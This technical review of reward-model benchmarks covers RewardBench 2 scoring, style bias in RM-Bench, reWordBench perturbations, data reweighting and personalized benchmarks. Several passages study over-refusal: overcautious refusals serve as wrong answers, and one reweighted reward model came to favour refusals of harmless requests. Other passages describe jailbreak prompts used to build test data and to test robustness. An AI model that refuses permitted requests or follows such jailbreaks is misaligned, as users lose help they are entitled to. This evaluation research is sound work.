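In the Ties domain, a good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Malik and colleagues combine two conditions. Write C for the set of correct answers, W for the set of wrong ones and r for a score. The first condition is that even the lowest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one:

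$$\min_{c \in C} r_c > \max_{w \in W} r_w$$

The second is that the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min_{c \in C} r_c - \max_{w \in W} r_w \; > \; \max_{c \in C} r_c - \min_{c \in C} r_c$$

The paper gives this rule only in words, so measuring the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong one is an interpretation. It calls the final result a weighted score but does not state the weights.

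Here are three imaginary reward models scoring four answers to "Name a color of the rainbow". Brown is the only wrong answer.

| | Red | Green | Indigo | Brown | Gap | Spread | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Both |
| Model B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | First only |
| Model C | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 | Neither |

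Models A and B would have the same ranking accuracy. In RLHF, however, model B would reward a policy far more for switching from "indigo" to "red" than from "brown" to "indigo", so the policy would probably learn to answer "red" every time.

Ties is the only domain in which the size of the gaps between scores matters. Adding a constant to all the scores, or doubling them, would not change the result, so the rule does not depend on a reward model's arbitrary scale. The first condition is demanding, since with all seven colours and three wrong answers, random scores would meet it once in 120 attempts.

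### Scores by domain

The table shows a selection of the leading models in the published version of the paper. Those marked "judge" are LLM judges.

| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
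| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 75.4 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 54.4 |

The top model has only 8 billion parameters, though researchers have since questioned its score. It still failed a third of the items on precise instructions. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which scored above 95% on Safety and Focus, was only 12 points above chance on the precise instruction items. With 160 items, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the 4-point gap between Skywork and Gemini could easily be due to the choice of prompts. Developers who know the constraint in advance can avoid this weakness by using a program to check whether responses meet it.

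Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Math score among the leading models and the lowest Focus score. It chose an answer to the wrong question in nearly a fifth of the Focus cases, which is surprising for such a strong model. It may have given other qualities more weight, but some of the unchecked labels could also be wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.3% on Factuality is even stranger, because the researchers had kept only items on which this same model picked the official answer when asked for the most accurate reply. When they tested it as an ordinary judge, it lost more than a quarter of the points. Either the ordinary prompts led it to weigh other qualities, or its verdicts vary a good deal between attempts.

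Malik and colleagues also compared scores on several benchmarks for 17 reward models they had trained themselves. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench and 0.89 with scores on a test based on votes from Chatbot Arena users. But they had deliberately trained three of the 17 models on reversed labels, and these very poor models inflate the correlations. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.90 and 0.46.

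A correlation of 0.90 means the new benchmark ranks competent reward models in much the same order as the old one. The correlation with users' choices is weaker, at 0.46, and depends mostly on one model that did badly on both tests. However, the 14 models' scores on the user votes are within four points of each other, so chance differences could hide a real relationship.

Malik and colleagues found a lower correlation between scores on the two versions of RewardBench for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark.

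### The effects of base model, data and a second epoch

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to find out what raises a score. They varied the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (complete passes through the data). The Tulu preference mix has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The Skywork mix has about 80,000 pairs that its developers selected from existing datasets. Each row below gives the best run for one combination.

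| Starting model | Data | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 63.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 70.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.8 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | Both | 64.9 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 72.0 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 36.2 |
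| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.2 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 73.3 | 60.6 | 57.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 73.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 44.4 |

The Skywork data helped most with Focus and Safety, and the Tulu data with Factuality. Combining them gave the highest average for every starting model the researchers tried with both. The Tulu data's 13-point advantage on Factuality could come from learning GPT-4o's mistakes rather than from better knowledge. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and also supplied the benchmark's first factuality labels, so the benchmark would count some of those mistakes as correct.

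Three of the starting models in the table are Llama 3.1 8B Base, a raw language model, and the chat models that Meta and Ai2 each made by training it further. The reward model built from the raw version averaged 64.9, compared with 68.2 for Ai2's version and 72.8 for Meta's. What a language model learns before it becomes a reward model seems to carry over to the reward model. On Math, the reward model built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen beat the one built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, by 71.6% to 69.9%.

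Qwen has a slightly higher average than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the combined data, but only because of its 87.6 on Ties. On the other five domains, Llama averages 72.1 and Qwen 70.4. A developer who cared mainly about safety would prefer Llama, which scores nearly ten points higher in that domain.

Developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting. With Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Tulu data and a moderate learning rate, a second epoch raised the average score from 60.0 to 63.5, and a third lowered it to 61.9. At a higher learning rate, each extra epoch lowered the average, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then to 49.8. Gains in other setups were smaller, including 1.1 points with the Skywork data and 0.3 with Qwen. These small gains may be noise, since two runs with the same listed settings differed by about one point.

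### Scores from 2026

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, measured how much written guidance helps LLM judges. The researchers, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, took 100 labelled items from each domain except Ties. A language model used these items to write five candidate procedures for judging each domain. The researchers kept the two that worked best and a third made by merging them, added more specific principles to each, and chose the best-performing version. The judge reads this guidance before each verdict, without any change to its weights.

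On the remaining items, the guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average over the five domains from 68.3% to 86.8%. Its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 96.4% on Safety and from 45.0% to 76.1% on precise instructions, but only from 88.6% to 92.3% on Focus. In many of the cases it first got wrong, the judge must already have been able to detect a refusal or a broken constraint, but it lacked the benchmark's criterion for choosing the best answer. Because the guidance came from the benchmark's own labelled items, some of the gain may not carry over to other data, although Yue and colleagues report that guidance often transferred between related domains. Setting aside 100 items per domain also left only 60 for testing precise instructions.

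Qwen3-8B's average fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote its own rubric for each prompt before judging. It wrote these rubrics without seeing the replies, so they often left out the important difference between the replies or included a rigid requirement that didn't fit.

A 2025 model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, still ranks first in the comparison table in *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026. Its score of 78.2 is almost the same as in Malik and colleagues' results. Some of the table's figures come from a 2025 study, and others were measured for the paper. The paper's own two models, which draw random samples from a distribution of possible scores, reach 65.6 and 65.7, close to GPT-4o at 64.9. The first reached only 56.5 when it used one sample instead of the average of 32.

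### The same approach for images and law

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) applied the method to systems that work with both text and images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing an image, producing text and images together, and reasoning with images. There is often no checkable reason why one image is better than another, so the researchers relied on expert annotators and kept pairs on which they strongly agreed.

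People chose the preferred reply more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, reached 75 to 80% depending on the task. GPT-4o, which developers often use as a judge, reached 59%. The gap between the models and people is informative because the selection of pairs had removed most of the disagreement between annotators. For the same reason, the gap doesn't show how judges handle images on which experts differ.

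*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups 1,331 pairs of Chinese replies to legal questions into knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. A program or a language model scored the replies against the rubric, and the researchers kept a pair only if a person agreed with the resulting ranking.

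The model that led RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 70.9% on these pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model that the researchers prompted to judge, came first with 86.9%. LegalOne-8B, which was specially trained in law, scored 74.7%, behind the general-purpose Qwen3-8B at 75.7%.

The labels are less certain than labels that identify which program has a bug. In a second check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other 84% of the time when ties were left out. The chosen replies are on average a third longer than the rejected ones, and nearly twice as long in the decision category, so a preference for length would raise a model's score. When Huang and colleagues included a reference answer in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's rose from 80.5% to 88.7%.

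## Experiments that change style or wording but not correctness

A reward model could do well on RewardBench's maths pairs just by preferring terse solutions. To expose such shortcuts, researchers can change the length, formatting or wording of each reply, one at a time, while keeping its correctness fixed, and see whether the reward model still prefers the same reply. If the preference flips, that change must have caused it.

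*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. In the correct reply, the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong reply is identical except that it has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct reply 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Another wrong reply, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

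### Three styles for each reply

RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for maths and 441 for safety. Each prompt comes with a right reply and a wrong one.

For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions from AlpacaEval. The researchers then used a jailbreak prompt full of examples to make it insert factual errors into its answers. People checked that each original answer was right and each altered version was wrong, and dropped the question if either check failed. For code and maths, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers used test programs or reference answers to find one right and one wrong attempt.

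The safety prompts test for the same two kinds of mistake as RewardBench. In 157 cases, the prompt is harmless but sounds alarming, and the wrong reply is a refusal from GPT-4o, instructed to be overcautious. In the other 284, the request is harmful, GPT-4o's refusal is the right reply, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong one. For all other prompts in the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both replies.

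These replies were mostly long and formatted with Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o rewrote each one without the formatting, then summarised the plain version to make a concise one. With three styles of each reply, every prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong reply: concise | Wrong reply: detailed | Wrong reply: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right reply: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
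| **Right reply: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right reply: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right reply has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in the easy cells, the same style in the normal cells, and a less elaborate style in the hard cells.

A reward model that ignores content and always prefers the more elaborate style would score 100% on the easy cells, 0% on the hard ones, and 50% on the normal ones, where it can only guess. Its average would be 50%, the same as if it guessed everywhere, so the average alone can't distinguish a strong bias from no ability.

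A reward model can detect every error and still do badly. If correctness adds 1 point to a reply's score and each step up in style adds 1.2 points, the model gets every easy and normal cell right and every hard cell wrong, for an average of 67%. If each step in style adds only 0.6 points, the model fails only the cell that compares a concise correct reply with an incorrect one in Markdown, and its average is 89%. Low accuracy on the hard cells may therefore mean that a model misses errors, or that it detects them but gives style more weight. Its accuracy on the normal cells helps distinguish these two explanations.

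The styles differ in length much more in chat than in code. The right replies in chat average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in Markdown, compared with 503 and 664 in code. People checked the chat replies before GPT-4o rewrote them, and a summary a tenth as long could drop the detail that made a reply wrong. The wrong chat replies are also longer than the right ones within each detailed style (406 tokens against 351 in plain text), so a preference for length slightly favours the wrong answer even in the normal cells there.

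### Style bias in 2024 and since

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows four of them next to the imaginary model that scores style alone.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
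| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Style alone | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Skywork had the highest average but scored below 50% on the hard cells, as did 13 of the 20 leading models. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, had almost the same average but opposite biases. SOLAR did better when the correct reply was the plainer one.

Accuracy differed just as much between domains. Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. On the hard cells, it scored only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. This is partly because reward models often failed to detect the errors in these two domains, so their preferences depended on style. Even the correctness scores from Nemotron-340B-Reward, which rates verbosity separately, clearly distinguished right replies from wrong ones only on safety.

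Liu and colleagues also compared DPO models with classifiers trained on the same four preference datasets. The DPO models scored 2 to 5 points higher each time. Leaving out the reference model lowered their scores, as it did on RewardBench, and here they fell below the classifiers' scores.

Average scores have since risen. In October 2026, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) listed UniRRM-14B at 82.7% and RM-R1-14B, which first appeared in 2025 and writes out its reasoning before choosing a reply, at 81.1%. The older UltraRM-13B scored 57.2%. The paper's training method, which rewards a model for sound written critiques as well as for correct choices, raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.9% to 75.1%.

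These are averages over all nine cells, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from being less affected by style. Even with perfect scores on the easy and normal cells, UniRRM-14B would need about 48% on the hard ones to reach its average. Its actual score on those is probably well above that. Researchers have also found errors in some of RM-Bench's labels, which makes small differences between the leading models less reliable.

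### Rewording both replies

RM-Bench compares replies written in different styles. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs, mostly making the same change to both replies, and checks whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors or a faulty speech transcript. The rest target particular domains, for example by wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak.

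The researchers tested ten of the top models on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy before and after selected changes for two classifiers and one LLM judge, Skywork-Critic.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase prompt and replies | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
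| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swap the format of the final maths answers | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Mark correct code "bad" and buggy code "good" | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Add a jailbreak about an amoral chatbot | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% | 92% → 89% |

The maths result shows another shortcut in RewardBench. Every correct maths solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it lowered the Skywork classifier's score by 22 points. InternLM2's score did not fall, so the model apparently did not rely on the format, although it might still have used other clues, such as the length of the human-written solutions.

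Some of these drops are more worrying than others. The lookalike letters look normal to a person but turn ordinary words into strings that are rare in a model's training data, and a policy is unlikely to produce them unless training rewards it. The comments "bad" and "good" don't affect how a program runs, but they give false information and differ between the two replies. The paraphrases are closer to the text a reward model scores in use. However, Llama 3 70B wrote them, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand, so some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

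The changes also altered the ranking of the reward models. Of the seven classifiers, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a reply and its paraphrase. Their training data gives each reply y a target score s, based on human ratings. Writing ỹ for the paraphrase, the loss on each example is

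$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first part pulls the score towards the target, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions' scores. The researchers set α to 10, which gives the penalty a heavy weight.

| RewardBench section | Standard training: before → after the changes | With the penalty: before → after the changes |
|---|---|---|
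| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

A developer who looked only at the original RewardBench would choose the standard model in every section, but the model trained with the penalty does better on the altered pairs in three of the four. In the fourth, Safety, it does worse both before and after the alterations, although its score drops less. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less than the penalty did.

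The penalty also made the model more robust to changes that were not in its training data, such as typos. When the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies, an LLM judge preferred the more robust model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare other training methods of this kind.

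### Similar wording, different meaning

A reward model could keep its rankings stable under rewording and still be useless, for example if its scores depended only on a reply's general topic. Its scores must also respond when a small change in wording alters the meaning. The consistency benchmark in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Lambert and colleagues cited in their 2023 proposal, tests this with pairs of similar instructions that need different answers. One instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, and its partner asks for those in additive ones. A reward model passes if it scores each instruction's own answer above its partner's. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B passed 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, while a majority vote of three of the researchers was right on 82.8% of a sample.

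The same reward models agreed with 75.6% of ordinary held-out labels. Training on examples in the benchmark's format raised the pass rate to 64.2% but held-out agreement only to 76.6%, so a developer watching held-out agreement would hardly have noticed the improvement. The improved reward model was used to train a policy on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Human raters put the usefulness of this policy's answers at 57.8% on average, compared with 50.9% for the original, but saw little difference in factual accuracy.

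### Reweighting the training data to reduce style bias

Much of the bias starts in the preference data, where the chosen reply is usually the longer one. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to correct it without collecting new pairs. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs, then estimated how giving more weight to each pair would change the model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard cells. They call this effect the pair's susceptibility:

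$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\right]$$

Here φ is the loss on one group of RM-Bench cells, ℓ_j is the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. The covariance is over many slightly varied copies of the trained model. If the copies that fit a pair unusually well also tend to do well on the hard cells, the susceptibility is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the hard-cell loss.

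The researchers then set a target of higher loss on the easy cells and lower loss on the hard ones, calculated the weights that should move the model in that direction, and retrained it from scratch. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
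| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard cells and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, so the overall average hardly changed. In chat, the style bias almost disappeared, with accuracy going from 90.5% on easy cells and 29.9% on hard ones to about 66% on both. Accuracy on the normal cells barely changed in chat, code or maths, which suggests that style influenced the model's judgments less but the model did not get better at finding errors. In code, where accuracy on the normal cells stayed close to chance, the new weights did not reduce the style bias.

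The damage was worst on harmless requests. On the easy cells, the reward model now preferred a short refusal to a longer, helpful answer almost half the time. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected reply was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop on the easy cells shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on the hard cells remained.

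Using a separate target for each domain and difficulty avoided most of this damage. It raised accuracy on the hard cells by 10.2 points and the overall average by 1.7, while accuracy on harmless requests in the easy cells fell by only 1.7 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

The researchers also tried weighting the pairs by length alone, with weights of about the same size. This overcorrected, making the model more accurate on the hard cells than on the easy ones, and the model lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2. The original weights correlated only weakly with the difference in length (−0.23), so the method must have used other information about the pairs.

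The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gain of 14.2 points was not measured on unseen data. They also looked at RewardBench 2 scores when choosing their settings. Reusing the weights provided some further evidence, raising hard-cell accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips. SteerRM, which takes less computing, suppresses a reward model's internal signals for Markdown formatting without retraining the model. In its main tests, its largest gain was 10.3 points on the hard cells, for a different reward model.

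### When style is part of quality

Someone who asks for an explanation might reasonably prefer a full answer with one small error to a correct 40-token answer. If so, a reward model that picks the longer reply in a hard cell isn't necessarily wrong, and the ideal score on those cells would be below 100%.

Liu and colleagues hold that a strong reward model should "consistently reject factually incorrect responses, regardless of style". This standard is easy to defend for code and maths, where neat headings can't make up for a program that fails or a wrong final answer. It also suits questions with a single factual answer, such as what Schrödinger's cat illustrates. It is less convincing for open-ended chat, because the concise replies are summaries and may leave out things the user wanted to know. A low score on the hard chat cells is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a low score on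 the hard maths cells, such as Skywork's 28.4%.

The normal cells largely avoid the objection, since both replies have the same style. Wu and colleagues use the same idea when they accept that quotation marks around a reply might justify a lower score, but argue that the better reply should still rank higher if both have them. They therefore mainly compare rankings, not scores. Their answer works less well for changes that affect the two replies differently, such as the misleading comments in code.

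Removing every preference for longer replies would be a mistake, as the harmless safety prompts show. A helpful answer is nearly always longer than a refusal because it contains the help the user asked for. The reward model in Wang and colleagues' experiment became less biased, as measured by RM-Bench, but worse at choosing which reply to give to these prompts.

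## Tests in which the better answer depends on the user

Controlled pairs usually leave out questions of taste, such as how long a reply should be, because the better reply depends on who is asking. One user may want a legal definition in two sentences, while another wants a friendly explanation with examples.

Since 2025, researchers have built tests that supply this missing context, such as a user's earlier choices, past questions or reason for asking. The right reply is the one that suits that user. In principle, a reward model that has learned only which replies most annotators prefer should do badly on these tests.

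### Choices by real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present PRISM in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant held six conversations with language models and used a slider to rate up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, with scores recorded from 1 to 100. The instructions directed two-thirds of the conversations towards participants' values or controversial subjects. Participants' preferences varied widely. In the US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time.

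In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) turned PRISM and Chatbot Arena into a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench. They kept users with at least five preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini look for questions on which personal taste might matter. They then kept only the pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This left 1,338 pairs from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM users. The task is to predict some of a user's choices from their other choices.

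| Reward model, built on Llama 3.3 70B | Chatbot Arena users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, told nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge, given demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| LLM judge, given examples of the user's choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Classifier trained on many users' choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same, with a description of each user | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The judges' low scores come partly from the filter, since some judges must be wrong whenever five of them disagree. The judge did better when given examples of a user's earlier choices, but not when given demographic details. But the classifier that had no information about individual users beat every personalized judge, and adding descriptions of the users improved it by less than the margin of error. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark by learning what people on these platforms tend to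 like, without adapting to individual users.

### Personalized RewardBench

The choices in PRISM and Chatbot Arena are real, but the reasons for them are often unknown. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers in which the reason for preferring one is explicit. (It is a separate benchmark from PersonalRewardBench.) Its questions come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a dataset built from questions people had posted with a longer explanation of what they wanted to know. Each question's rubric lists about five points that the user expected an answer to cover, and *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025) confirms that these points come from the user's explanation.

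The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. Each user's history consists of their ten most relevant earlier posts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both replies to each question, with a limit of 100 words. For the chosen reply, its prompt listed the rubric's points as things the user expected. For the rejected reply, the prompt listed the same points as things the user did not want, with an instruction to avoid them. Both prompts included the user's history, so both replies can sound personal.

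Five annotators divided up the replies and rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

| | Chosen replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The chosen replies beat the rejected ones by far the most on how well they suit the user, but they also scored higher on every measure of general quality, by up to 0.67 points. This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the replies differ only in how well they suit the user. A reward model could get many pairs right just by preferring the more helpful reply.

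An example from the paper shows how this happens. A user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen reply recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and suggests how to approach it. The rejected reply advises moving the research towards more interesting topics and never says whether to tell the supervisor. Nearly anyone would prefer the first reply, whatever their history, because only it answers the question. One of the rubric's points was communication with the supervisor, so Gemini left the question unanswered when it wrote a reply that avoided the rubric. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal rubrics overlap with general standards. They say they did not hand-pick this example, so such pairs may be common.

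In the main test, the reward models did not see the user's history at all.

| Reward model or judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Simple classifier using only words such as "the" and "of" | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
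| Gemini 3 Flash, given the rubric and history | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Gemini scored 72 to 76% without the user's history or the rubric, and 98 to 99% with the rubric. The lower scores mainly show how often the reply that suits the user also looks better to a judge who knows nothing about that user. The higher scores show that the labels are clear to a judge who has the rubric. Ma and colleagues interpret the gap of more than 20 points as a failure to infer what individual users want, but without the history, Gemini had only the question to infer this from.

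Style may also explain some of the successes, since the simple classifier reached 61 to 65% accuracy without any information about content. Unlike the reward models, however, it had trained on other pairs from the benchmark. When the researchers had another model paraphrase all the replies, six reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, so these models probably weren't relying on the exact wording.

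Giving reward models the raw history made them less accurate, perhaps because they had been trained only on prompts and replies. Ma and colleagues got better results by training a separate language model to predict the rubric from the question and history. With the predicted rubric, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history. The researchers also fine-tuned reward models for personalization. Information about the user improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

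### A downstream test with six reward models

Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models with higher scores led to better outputs. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 replies from a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and then to train that policy with PPO. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct graded the results against the users' rubrics.

| Reward model | Average accuracy on the benchmark | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank in PPO |
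|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 ranking and 0.37 with the PPO ranking. The corresponding correlations were 0.09 and 0.03 for the personalized version of Chatbot Arena, and 0.09 and 0.14 for the PRISM version. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy.

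The evidence is too weak for that claim. With only six models, a random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark did identify the best reward model, but it ranked InternLM2-1.8B last, and that model came second in both tests.

Ma and colleagues also report a score of 0.92 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. But by the paper's formula, any ranking of these six models that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

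The comparison with the other two benchmarks also favours Personalized RewardBench, because the downstream test used its questions and rubrics. Another problem is that the researchers set the KL penalty to zero in the PPO runs, which removed the usual check on the policy's drift. Two of the six trained policies scored lower on average than the untrained one.

### RMGAP: the same request for different purposes

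*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the user's preference in the prompt, so a reward model doesn't need the user's history. In one item about armed robbery, the first prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents who wants a precise, objective definition. The second asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a community safety workshop. A short, formal definition is the right reply only to the first prompt.

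RMGAP has 1,097 items: 397 for chat, 253 for writing, 225 for reasoning and 222 for safety. Each item has four replies to the same basic request that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these traits has five levels, and the researchers required any two replies in an item to be at least eight levels apart in total across the traits. They then used a language model to write a prompt to suit each reply, based on all four replies. Each prompt describes a situation or need without naming the style. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 12 prompts per item.

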